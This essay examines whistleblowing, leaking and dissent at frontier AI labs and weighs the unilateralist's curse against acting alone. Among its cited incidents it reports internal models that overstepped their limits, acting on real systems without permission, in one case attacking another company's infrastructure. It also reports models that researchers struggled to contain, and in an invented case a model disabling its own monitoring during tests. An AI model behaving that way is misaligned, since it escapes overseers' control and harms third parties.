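# Whistleblowing and leaking at AI labs, and the case against acting alone

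## What counts as whistleblowing, leaking and public dissent

A whistleblower is someone inside an organisation who discloses wrongdoing or serious danger to someone who may be able to act on it. Whistleblowing has a long history in aviation and finance, and the United States has specific statutes for it in both industries. It is recent in artificial intelligence, where it centres on a few companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies are known in the industry as labs. A lab's insiders are the current and former employees, contractors and board members who know things about it that outsiders do not. Since 2024 some insiders have complained to regulators, talked to reporters or resigned with a public warning, at times against the judgment of colleagues who had the same evidence.

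Many laws and some company policies promise whistleblowers protection, on the grounds that others need to hear what they know. Philosophers have described a reason for caution called the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning people can each take a step alone, the step will be taken too often, because one person's misjudgment is enough.

### What insiders can see

A lab's public products are a poor guide to what it has built. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that its staff relied heavily on an unreleased model, "Model 2", for coding and other internal work, and that it had no plans to release it. Three months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources to describe models at both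 companies that were far more powerful than anything on sale and that researchers had struggled to contain in internal tests. Anthropic chose to tell the public about Model 2, but the public learned from people who talked to a reporter that many employees doubted such models could ever be safe to release.

Failures at AI labs can stay hidden from the public for months. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million contractor chats. The public found out in August (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Fortune (2026) reported in September that models under internal test at Anthropic and OpenAI had also acted on real systems without permission, in one case by attacking the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026)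 observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, the labs alone decide what the public learns of such incidents.

Broken commitments are even harder to spot. Labs publish safety frameworks, in which they promise certain tests and safeguards as their models grow more capable. The evidence of whether staff kept those promises is in logs, approval emails and meetings. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) concludes that organisation charts, board minutes and public statements may be too general to show an outside reviewer a gap between policy and practice. The system logs and internal messages that could show one are among a lab's most confidential material.

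In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter argued that labs had only weak duties to share information about the risks of their systems with governments and no duty to share it with anyone else, which left staff "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The signatories had a personal stake in the argument, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested from academics, also found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry. It recommended protecting whistleblowers as one way to reduce that opacity.

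Information about a lab can also come out through third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test its models or examine incidents there. Anthropic gave one evaluator, METR, an unredacted copy of a report on the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging people's work, according to METR's (2026) review. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's researchers access to their most capable internal models. But each company could keep its non-public information out of the published text, and could have withdrawn at any point without a public announcement. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies and that it dropped some unflattering claims it considered neither solid nor central. Insiders can reveal information without negotiating such terms, which is why they are useful and why labs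 fear them.

### The research definition

Most researchers start from the definition that the management scholars Near and Miceli gave in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). In it, a whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to act on them.

Near and Miceli add that the discloser lacks the authority to stop the practice. A chief executive who cancels a dangerous project is therefore not a whistleblower, but a board member who loses the vote on it and then writes to a regulator is. Anonymous disclosers also count, as do people whose job is to report wrongdoing, such as internal auditors. Auditors may still suffer for reporting, and Near and Miceli mention one at the Defense Department who said he had been moved against his will after reporting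 what a contractor charged for aircraft parts.

The key word for what the person discloses is "illegitimate". Near and Miceli take it from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an act is legitimate when an organisation's members and the wider society accept that the organisation has the authority to do it. For example, some firms once made employees buy the firm's own products, a rule that stopped being legitimate when employees stopped accepting it. The judgment that a practice is wrong therefore begins with the observer, who may well disagree with management. On this view, someone who merely suggests improvements to practices they dislike is not a whistleblower.

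This fits AI labs awkwardly because much of what worries insiders breaks no law, as the signatories of the 2024 letter complained, and a lab that trains a very powerful model may be doing what society currently allows. That is a reason to count serious danger alongside wrongdoing, which has legal precedent. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts California, whose law it cites as protecting reports of illegal acts, with New York, where reports of a serious and specific risk to public health or safety can qualify.

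Scholars have disagreed most about who must receive a disclosure for it to count as whistleblowing. Some count only disclosures made outside the organisation. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes one definition that requires a release of non-public information "as a moral protest", outside the normal channels. Near and Miceli include internal complaints if they go to someone other than the immediate supervisor. They argue that whistleblowing threatens an organisation because it challenges the chain of authority, and that going over a manager's head already does this. They also thought it was too early to exclude internal complainants whom nobody had yet studied.

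The last element is the hope of change, since a whistleblower picks a recipient who might bring it about. That hope seems to matter a great deal. In a 1981 survey of American federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80% of respondents named effectiveness as one of the two most important motives for reporting, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. Civil servants' circumstances are very different from those of AI researchers with valuable shares, so the proportions may not carry over.

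### Five acts that the press runs together

News coverage tends to group unhappy insiders together, though they may have done quite different things. For instance, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) covered insiders' warnings together with a report on sabotage risk and the news that OpenAI had dismantled a safety team.

The mildest option is an internal report to a compliance office, an anonymous hotline or the board. Microsoft's safety framework, for example, lets employees report this way, anonymously if they choose, and promises not to retaliate (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Confidential information stays inside the company, which can correct the problem without public embarrassment. However, the people who receive the report may be the people who caused the problem.

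A report to a regulator takes information outside the lab, but to officials who can investigate and who have their own duties to keep secrets. Its effectiveness depends on how well those officials understand it, and Wilson and colleagues list the shortage of technical staff in government agencies among the reasons labs know so much more than their overseers.

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, usually to a journalist and usually anonymous. Leaking and whistleblowing only partly overlap. An employee who tells a reporter that a lab hid a failed safety test has done both, while one who passes on the price of next month's product has only leaked. Readers of an anonymous leak cannot judge the source's position or motives and must rely on the reporter to have done so.

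People can resign with a public warning without revealing any secrets. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit", leaving an organisation, from "voice", speaking up about it, and a resignation letter in a newspaper combines the two. A researcher named Coxon, who quit Anthropic in 2026, feared that competition would push even careful labs to take greater risks, but he did not believe Anthropic was cutting corners at the time, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He alleged no wrongdoing and exposed no documents, so by Near and Miceli's definition he was dissenting rather than whistleblowing, though the public listened because of where he had worked.

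The fifth act is the theft of secrets for a rival or a state. It can look like a leak, since in both cases a file has gone somewhere it should not. The difference is that a regulator or a newspaper might use the file to make the lab change its conduct, whereas a rival wants it in order to copy the product. Wilson and colleagues usefully point out that a training technique may well be a trade secret, while the finding that a model poses a substantial risk need not be.

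In one invented case, an engineer discovers that a safety filter has been off for weeks, and her manager tells her to forget it. She writes to the board's safety committee, hears nothing, and a month later writes to the state attorney general. She has made an internal report and then a report to a regulator. Near and Miceli expected that a person whose first complaint fails would often start again with a new audience.

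If a contractor sends a journalist the launch date and a few screenshots of an unreleased chatbot because he enjoys being a source, that is only a leak. If an engineer copies training code on his last day and takes it to a competitor, that is theft, even if he believes the world will be safer with two strong labs than with one. It is theft because his new employer has no power to correct the old one and every reason to use the code.

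The last case is harder. A lab invites an outside evaluator to review its tests of an unreleased model, and a manager asks a safety researcher to walk the evaluator through the summary. The evaluator asks whether there were other test runs. The researcher says there were, that the model switched off its own monitoring in two of them, and that the summary omits both. The manager had not wanted any of this to come up.

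The classification depends more on the lab's agreement with the evaluator than on the manager's wishes. *Third-party compliance reviews* lists staff interviews and casual conversations with employees among a reviewer's possible sources. If the agreement allows questions about the tests, the researcher has honestly answered a question the lab had permitted, which is closest to an internal report. If the agreement limits the evaluator to the summary, the researcher has disclosed confidential information without permission, which strictly fits the definition of a leak. It is an unusual leak, though, because the information goes no further than people who have promised to protect it. METR (2026), for example, gives unreleased models code names and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see what the model wrote.

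Telling the evaluator would be whistleblowing too, because the researcher went around the manager to report a misleading summary to someone who could do something about it. Its purpose is closest to that of a report to a regulator, but an evaluator cannot compel a lab to do anything. The exemption in American trade-secret law that Wilson and colleagues describe also covers disclosures to government officials and lawyers, not to evaluators. If the researcher had gone on to explain how the lab trained the model, that part would have been a breach of confidence, with no safety concern to excuse it.

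### Agreements and shares

Nondisclosure agreements are one of three ordinary features of employment at a lab that make speaking out riskier. These contracts forbid revealing confidential information, and they usually still bind people after they leave. Labs have good reason to want them, since a training technique loses much of its value once a rival has it. But a clause that covers everything non-public also covers a failed safety test. Someone who breaks the agreement risks a lawsuit. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recounts how Christopher Wylie took that risk when he exposed Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of Facebook profiles. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported that by November 2026 staff at Google DeepMind in London were growing frustrated with such terms. People may also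 think that the contract forbids more than it does. One AI employee said in an anonymous survey that going to the government would have breached a confidentiality agreement, although the trade-secret exemption exists for that purpose. This single answer, which Wilson and colleagues quote ahead of the survey's full results, shows that the belief exists but not how common it is.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals no secrets. A former employee who has signed one could breach it by quoting the company's own published test results in a critical essay. It therefore restricts public warnings that a nondisclosure agreement would allow. Companies often present the agreement when an employee leaves and make something valuable conditional on signing. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, had to choose between nearly $2 million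 in shares he had already earned and his right to warn the public, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He risked the shares by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and the company backed down after press coverage.

Those shares are the third feature. Labs pay staff partly in equity, which employees earn, or "vest", by staying. Under the usual four-year schedule, nothing vests in the first twelve months, and then a quarter of the total vests at once, which is known as the cliff. OpenAI has dropped the cliff, as Walker reported in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. Fortune (2026) reported in February that stock pay at OpenAI averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Dismissed employees lose whatever has not vested. Vested shares are safer, unless the contract contains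 an equity clawback, a power to cancel or withhold shares that the employee has already earned. Even without a clawback, employees may have to wait years to sell, and a disclosure that damages the company in that time lowers the value of their shares along with everyone else's. A stock-market listing helps only gradually. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, billions of insiders' shares were still locked up, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

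Near and Miceli describe whistleblowing as a chain of four decisions. The observer decides whether a practice is wrong and whether to report it, and the organisation then decides whether to stop the practice and whether to punish the person who reported it. An insider with a strict contract and a great deal of money at stake may make the first two decisions without consulting anyone. Colleagues may have seen the same test results and said nothing, perhaps from fear or perhaps because they thought the results harmless, and the insider cannot easily tell which. People in that position act alone on their own reading of the evidence, which raises the question of whether they should doubt themselves more than they do.

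## The unilateralist's curse and how it works

Suppose five safety researchers at a lab have seen the same worrying test results, and any of them could send the results to a newspaper. All five want what is best for the public. Four decide that publication would do more harm than good. The fifth disagrees and sends the file, so the other four's restraint has no effect. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) presents this problem, the unilateralist's curse, as a mathematical model in which every member of the group is honest and competent. Real insiders may differ from the people in the model in ways that matter, but the argument is simple enough to check by hand.

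### The model

In the model, any one of N people can take an action alone. The action's true value for the common good, V, is the same whoever takes it, and nobody knows what it is. Each person's estimate equals V plus a random error, which is independent of the other errors and equally likely to be positive or negative. Each person acts if their own estimate is above zero. Since one person is enough, the action happens whenever the highest of the N estimates is above zero.

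If V is negative, each person has a probability p of wrongly acting because their error pushes their estimate above zero. The chance that all N people correctly hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose an action has a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person then acts wrongly 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is 57.8% in a group of five and 98.7% in a group of 25, even though nobody in the larger group has worse judgement than the person deciding alone. Mistakes are less likely when the action is more harmful, but at a true value of −2, where one person acts wrongly 2.3% of the time, at least one person in a group of 25 still does so 43.7% of the time. As the group grows, the chance approaches 100%, unless there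 is some limit to how wrong a person can be.

The same arithmetic makes good actions more likely. If the true value is +1, one person wrongly holds back 15.9% of the time. Everyone has to make that mistake for the action not to happen, and with five people this occurs about once in 10,000 cases. A disclosure that would help the public is therefore almost certain to come out if several people can make it and each follows their own judgement.

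Whether five independent deciders do better than one thus depends on how often the actions they consider are good. If actions worth +1 and −1 are equally common, five do worse, because the extra harmful actions outweigh the extra good ones. Five do better only if nearly three quarters of the actions are good.

Bostrom and colleagues contrast the curse with Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which shows that a group's average judgement tends to improve as the group grows, provided its members are right more often than not and err independently. A group that votes therefore benefits from its size. When any member can act alone, however, the most optimistic member's estimate determines whether anyone acts, and that estimate tends to rise further above the truth as the group grows.

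The problem also arises in reverse, when an action needs everybody and any one person can block it. In the Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the god Baldr could leave the underworld if everything wept for him, but one giantess refused. Vetoes in the United Nations Security Council can work the same way. Keeping a secret fits either description, because it needs the cooperation of everyone who knows the secret, and any one of them can reveal it.

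### The likeness to auctions

The idea of the unilateralist's curse comes from the winner's curse, a problem in auctions. Engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described the winner's curse in 1971, after noticing that tracts the company won at auction tended to hold less oil than its experts had predicted. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains that a tract is worth roughly the same to every company, but each company's experts estimate that worth with some error. The highest bid usually comes from a company whose experts guessed too high. The more companies bid, the more the winner is likely to have overestimated.

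Max Bazerman and William Samuelson showed the effect with business students at Boston University, who bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. A group can be too cautious on average and still make a mistake when the boldest estimate decides the outcome.

Bidders want a bargain for themselves, whereas the people in the unilateralist model are trying to do good. Another difference is that an overconfident bidder loses his own money and may learn from it, while a mistaken disclosure mostly harms other people.

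### Three ways to conform

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a remedy, the principle of conformity. Under this principle, well-meaning people who can act alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the excess action that the curse would otherwise produce. The paper describes three ways to follow it.

The first remedy is for the people who could each act alone to share their evidence and reasoning, which may resolve their disagreement. But they cannot always identify one another, and discussion often leaves them divided even when they have the same facts. If the dispute is about whether to release information, sharing it widely in order to discuss it may amount to releasing it.

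The second is for each person to adjust their own estimate. A sensible bidder offers less than the tract seems to be worth, because the winner has probably guessed too high. Someone thinking of acting alone can reason the same way. Her choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others have probably judged the action harmful. She should therefore ask how good the action is likely to be given that she is the most enthusiastic person in the group. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much caution this requires when true values cluster around zero with the same spread as the errors. In a group of two, each person should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and in a group of four, only if it exceeds 1.

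The third way is to follow a rule about who decides, even when one privately disagrees with the result, or in their slogan to "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that stops the most optimistic person from deciding will work. Even letting the group's tallest member choose would remove the bias, though the decision would then depend on one person's judgement. More practical rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or, where that is impossible, to imagine how the vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could decide together how to handle its risks, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February.

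With five people and the same errors as before, the options compare as follows.

| Rule | Harmful action (−1) happens | Good action (+1) happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| Each acts only above the best shared threshold, about 1.1 | about 8% | about 95% |
| One designated person decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| All pool their estimates and act on the average | 1.3% | 98.7% |

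The threshold works well for a method that requires no communication. Voting and pooling work better, but people must be able to find each other and talk freely.

It is harder to decide who should vote. Restricting the vote to people able to act excludes everyone else the action affects. It can also skew the result, since people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have put themselves in a position to take it. Widening the vote brings in people who lack the facts. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas suggested a way around this for secrets in an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013). The people who know the secret could ask whether outsiders, if they knew it too, would want it released to a world that did not.

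### What rational people would do

The model's result depends on people acting on their own estimates without allowing for the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, shows what happens when everyone allows for it. In its version of the model, publishing a risky scientific paper is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist has a private impression that is right, say, 75% of the time.

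Suppose three scientists each plan to publish if their own impression is favourable, and one of them has a favourable impression. She knows her choice matters only if the other two stay silent, which under this plan means both had unfavourable impressions. With two impressions against one, there is a 25% chance that publication is good, so she should keep quiet. But if all three reason like this and always keep quiet, she learns nothing from the others' silence and should trust her own impression.

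The scientists can avoid this circularity if each one with a favourable impression publishes only some of the time, at random. With 15 scientists, the right frequency is about 15%. Armstrong (2012) had proved more generally, in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, that if identical people who cannot communicate all adopt the best strategy they could share, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

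Anticipating the curse helps a good deal but does not solve the problem. Fifteen scientists who each follow their own impressions publish a harmful paper 98.7% of the time. If they randomise as the essay recommends, they publish it about 43% of the time and fail to publish a good paper about 18% of the time. A majority vote makes each of these mistakes less than 2% of the time. The essay calls its rational agents "still rather lousy" and recommends that they collaborate.

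Whether real people reason this way is uncertain. The essay cites a study of American federal auctions in which firms bid with impressive rationality. Thaler reports an earlier analysis of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico, which found that 12 of 18 firms or consortiums would have earned more by bidding less. In the laboratory, students in larger groups bid more aggressively when they should have bid more cautiously, and construction managers who bid for contracts for a living did no better than students. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, conclude that the winner's curse survives high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among very experienced bidders. An insider may consider a disclosure only once in a career, which leaves little chance to learn from practice.

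### Where the curse matters in practice

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom and Sandberg at Oxford, accepted the argument but thought that in practice societies often manage the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage of testing, because later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Most new businesses fail, but a market economy benefits when people try anyway. In such cases an individual can safely be too optimistic, since others will check the result.

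Armstrong expected the curse to cause problems where such checks are missing, and he named three kinds of case: small chances of disaster, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He thought future AI would belong to all three. He warned large technology firms not to trust their first judgement of whether a launch is wise, because they can release a product to a huge number of people before any regulator reacts. Several labs that could each release a dangerous model are in the same position as several researchers who could each leak a file. The curse is therefore a reason for caution about launches as well as leaks, and a leak may stop a bad launch.

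### Secrets and the historical record

Many of the paper's examples are about secrets. In the first, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of the group want to keep it quiet, but one mentions it at a conference. In a real example from 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* published the workings of the hydrogen bomb, which only four governments were thought to know. Its staff judged that exposing nuclear secrecy to public debate was worth the risk of helping other countries build the weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat at first decided to tell nobody that splitting uranium might allow a bomb. When war broke out, he feared a German weapon and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and his co-authors credit this with starting Britain's bomb project.

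They also mention the government documents that WikiLeaks and Edward Snowden released. The more journalists who have such material, the more likely one of them is to publish it. People who have taken up the idea still associate it with leaking. *Unilateralist's curse*, an entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, gives leaks about weapons technology as its first example.

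The HIV and hydrogen-bomb examples concern knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, while Snowden's documents concerned a government's conduct. The mathematical model treats both alike, because it includes only the value of an action and the error in each person's estimate of that value. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether *The Progressive* or Rotblat had been wrong. Their clearest example of harm was the release of rabbits in Australia in 1859.

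"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" makes the larger concession that it is "not at all clear" that following the principle would have done good overall in the past. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. The main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record that showed how hopeless the American position in the Vietnam War was. Most of the people with access to the documents presumably thought he should not leak them, so if he had followed the result of an imagined vote among them, he would have kept the papers secret. The 2013 version went further, admitting that the principle appeared to tell Galileo to obey the Church and that this was "embarrassing" for the argument.

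They reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that succeeded and forget a larger number that failed. They also suggest that Ellsberg might have reached a different answer if he had included the public in his imaginary vote, though a principle whose answer depends on who votes offers less guidance than it seems to. The 2013 version adds that past dissidents may have been lucky. Scientists in particular were in effect all making a single bet on the benefits of discovery, which could turn out well even if it was unwise.

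*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, uses the concession to argue against the principle. It lists people who did great good by acting alone, among them Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that loyalty, conformity and punishment already hold most people back. A general duty to conform would only add to that pressure. The list can be criticized as selective, since nobody compiles a similar list of forgotten blunders. The point about pressure is stronger, and Bostrom and colleagues had already made it. If other forces have discouraged independent action too much, the curse may have brought the amount of it closer to what it should be.

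Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suspect that pressures to conform have weakened in science, where originality now wins prizes, and that this has made the curse more dangerous there. But the 2013 version of their paper warns against correcting one bias while leaving its opposite in place. The case for conformity at a lab therefore depends on how strongly contracts, money and colleagues already discourage insiders from speaking out.

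## Does the model fit a whistleblower?

An insider could read the mathematics of the unilateralist's curse as advice to keep quiet. Suppose she thinks the public should know about a failed safety test, but none of the twenty colleagues who saw the same result has told anyone. If she discloses it, she acts on the group's most favourable estimate of the value of disclosure, so on this reading she should assume she is mistaken and say nothing.

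That argument rests on six premises:

1. Many people could make the same disclosure.
2. They know the same facts.
3. They make their mistakes independently of one another.
4. Their silence shows that they think disclosure would do harm.
5. All of them want what is best for everybody.
6. One disclosure settles the matter, and nobody can undo it.

In a footnote to the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real people will probably have different starting beliefs, overlapping information and only a rough idea of how many others could act. These differences from the model matter much more for some disclosures than for others.

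### Who else could disclose it, and what they know

The curse arises only when several people could each act alone. In *Snitches Get Stitches*, Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues (2020) reviewed case studies from Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity. In most of them, only a few people had known about the wrongdoing, and sometimes only one. The researchers were studying how easily an employer could identify the source, but the number of people who know also determines how strong the curse is. They regard Edward Snowden, who worked among tens of thousands of technical staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), as typical of a tiny minority of whistleblowers.

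AI labs have some secrets that many people know and others that only a few know. More than two dozen people talked to Axios about the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, so even more could have. But perhaps only the three people who drafted a report to a regulator know what they left out.

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, talked to an experimental chatbot called LaMDA and concluded that it was sentient. His colleagues disagreed, but he took the claim to members of Congress and the public, and Google put him on paid leave. According to Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022), a Google spokesman replied that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that the company knew of nobody else who made such claims. Google had an interest in saying this, but Fortune (2022) reported that the AI researchers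 who argued about the case on Twitter all agreed that LaMDA was not sentient. If each of 300 people independently has a one-in-200 chance of becoming convinced of something false, the chance that at least one of them does is 78%.

Lemoine's colleagues could also examine the same system he had. Colleagues are less likely to share the same evidence when a lab restricts information to those who need it. Suppose an engineer knows that a safety filter was off in March, and a policy officer knows that the lab told a regulator it was on. Neither has any reason to speak. A third employee who sees both facts can recognise the false statement. The other two's silence is no evidence that she is wrong, because only people who know both facts could have reached the same conclusion and chosen not to speak.

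But she may be the one who is missing information. Perhaps a second filter covered the same traffic, or the lab corrected its statement a week later. Her colleagues would then be silent because they know more than she does. She can often find out by asking, which does far less damage than a mistaken disclosure, although having asked makes her easier to identify if the story comes out later.

### Mistakes that colleagues share

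The 98.7% chance that at least one of 25 people takes a harmful action depends on their errors being independent. If all 25 made exactly the same error, they would all make the same decision, and the chance would fall to 15.9%. If half of the variation in their errors were common to all of them, it would be about 69%.

People at a lab are prone to the same mistakes. They hear the same briefings and hold shares in the same company, and the lab probably hired many of them because they believed in its work. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% take their opinion from one guru. Their agreement is little more evidence than one person's opinion, while the other 10% are better evidence because they follow many different teachers and still agree that the guru is wrong. On this reasoning, an insider learns more when an outside academic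 and a former employee of a rival lab agree than when 20 members of her own team do.

Insiders may also share an error. Staff who believe the world needs their lab to succeed will tend to underrate disclosures that hurt it. Suppose all 25 insiders rate every disclosure 2 points too low, which is twice the usual size of an individual's error. A good disclosure (+1) then looks to them like a harmful one (−1). If each acts alone, somebody still makes the good disclosure 98.7% of the time, and somebody makes a truly harmful one only 3.3% of the time. A majority vote would almost never release either. Bostrom and colleagues concede in another footnote that the curse could usefully offset a bias like this, though they think such situations may be rare.

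The bias can also favour disclosure. Labs recruit safety researchers partly from circles where people already expect AI to end in catastrophe, and someone with that expectation may mistake an ordinary engineering error for a scandal. If a team leans towards alarm, even a few of its members will often make harmful disclosures, and checking with a like-minded colleague will not help much.

### What silence shows

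In the model, everyone who judges a disclosure good makes it, so anyone who stays silent must have judged it harmful. But insiders at a lab have careers and shares to lose, so many who favour a disclosure may never make it.

Suppose 25 insiders know about something, and only 2% of those who think disclosure is right dare to make it. The 2% is an assumption chosen to show the effect of fear. Each insider wrongly favours a harmful disclosure (value −1, error 1) with probability 15.9%, and so makes it with probability 0.02 × 0.159, or about 0.3%. The chance that at least one of the 25 does so is 7.6%. Each favours a good disclosure (value +1) with probability 84.1% and makes it with probability 1.7%, so the chance that at least one does is only 34.6%. The usual mistake is now silence, since the group fails to make a good disclosure almost two times in three.

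Urging these insiders to be cautious makes matters worse. If the 25 frightened insiders adopt even the threshold of 1 that Bostrom and colleagues recommend for a group of four, the harmful disclosure happens 1.1% of the time and the good one 22.2%. Where both kinds are equally common, the rule prevents six or seven harmful disclosures in every hundred, but also about twelve good ones.

More courage would help, up to a point. Under the same assumptions, the group does best when about one in ten of those who favour disclosure dare to make it. If they all dare, they disclose almost everything, good or bad. The curse is therefore a serious objection where speaking is safe, but a much weaker one where it is dangerous.

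Fear also changes what an insider can infer from her colleagues. Suppose 20 of them have seen the evidence, would speak freely if they thought it right, and have said nothing. Such a colleague stays silent 15.9% of the time if disclosure would be good and 84.1% of the time if it would be harmful. Each silent colleague multiplies the odds that disclosure would be good by 0.159/0.841, or about 0.19. All 20 together multiply them by about three in a quadrillion, which should outweigh almost any private conviction.

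If the same 20 colleagues act on a favourable view only 2% of the time, nearly all of them stay silent either way. Each is silent 98.3% of the time when disclosure would be good and 99.7% of the time when it would be harmful. Together, the 20 silences multiply the odds that disclosure is good by about 0.76, so an insider who started at 50% should lower her estimate to 43%. If the colleagues acted on a favourable view 20% of the time, the multiplier would be about 0.05. She needs to know how freely her colleagues could speak before she can learn anything from their silence. Errors the colleagues share weaken the evidence further, because the 20 silences then amount to fewer than 20 independent judgements.

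*Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes a similar test that the philosopher Charles Pigden uses for conspiracy theories. He calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain much by exposing it. If a defectible conspiracy has supposedly lasted for years and nobody has exposed it, that is a reason to doubt it exists. When members would lose a lot by exposing a conspiracy, the lack of a whistleblower is much weaker evidence against it.

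In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate how often insiders expose a secret, using three that came out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, and faulty forensic science at the FBI. He estimated that the chance of exposure per person per year was about 4 in a million in the first two cases and 245 in a million at the FBI. Even at the FBI's rate, a group of 25 would need more than a century to reach an even chance of exposing its secret. Grimes deliberately kept the estimates low by counting staff who probably knew nothing, and he had only three cases, all of them exposed. The true rates may be many times higher, but even then a year or two of silence from a small group would not be surprising.

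People who favour a disclosure may stay silent out of fear, or because they expect somebody else to make it. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) models witnesses who each decide whether to accept a personal loss to bring about a good outcome, when one of them is enough. People count as moral if they value the outcome more than they mind the loss. Suppose they value it twice as much. If 90% of people are moral, a lone witness reports 90% of the time, but two witnesses rely on each other, and the chance that at least one reports is only 75%. If 30% are moral, a lone witness reports 30% of the time, but the chance that at least one of two reports is 51%, because a moral witness can't count on the other and so always reports.

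Campos-Mercade tested this in a laboratory, where participants with €10 could pay €3 to make sure a stranger received €5. People who had paid when alone paid less often in a group if they knew that most of the others had also paid when alone. He also reanalysed 80 studies of bystanders. In 48 of them, a person in need was more likely to get help from a group than from a lone bystander, and in the other 32 the lone bystander was more likely to help. He concludes that in companies, a group of witnesses is more likely than a single witness to report malpractice if few workers will risk retaliation, and less likely if most would. In either case, a witness who stays silent may be waiting for someone else to report it.

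Another experiment, *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility*, found that people with only altruistic motives left whistleblowing to others to a large extent, while people who stood to gain money from it did not. This fits poorly with the unilateralist model, which assumes that altruists act whenever they think an action is good.

Colleagues may believe a whistleblower's report and still refuse to support it. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models this for Britain's National Health Service. A colleague who gives evidence also draws investigators' attention to her own conduct, which may be part of the problem. In the model, she speaks up only if the wrong is serious enough to outweigh her effort, her own exposure and the risk that managers dismiss the report. Laws that protect the whistleblower's job do not reduce the colleague's exposure. The result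 is theoretical, but the same situation would easily arise at a lab where a whole team had skipped a test.

Agreement sometimes emerges only after one person has acted. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI labs were gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger had not resigned, but that did not mean he disagreed with Coxon.

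An insider who finds a safe way to count her colleagues' views doesn't have to guess what their silence means. In *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, Cashman (2026) proposes a method that could be used for collective whistleblowing, among other things. People sign a statement privately with a trusted administrator, who publishes all the names together only if enough people sign. A simpler version publishes only a verified number of supporters. Either would give an insider something close to the majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, without exposing a minority. The scheme needs a few committed signers to start it and an administrator who does not leak the list. Cashman also points out that his model covers only whether people join a coalition, and doesn't address whether the coalition does any good.

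### Whether everyone wants the same thing

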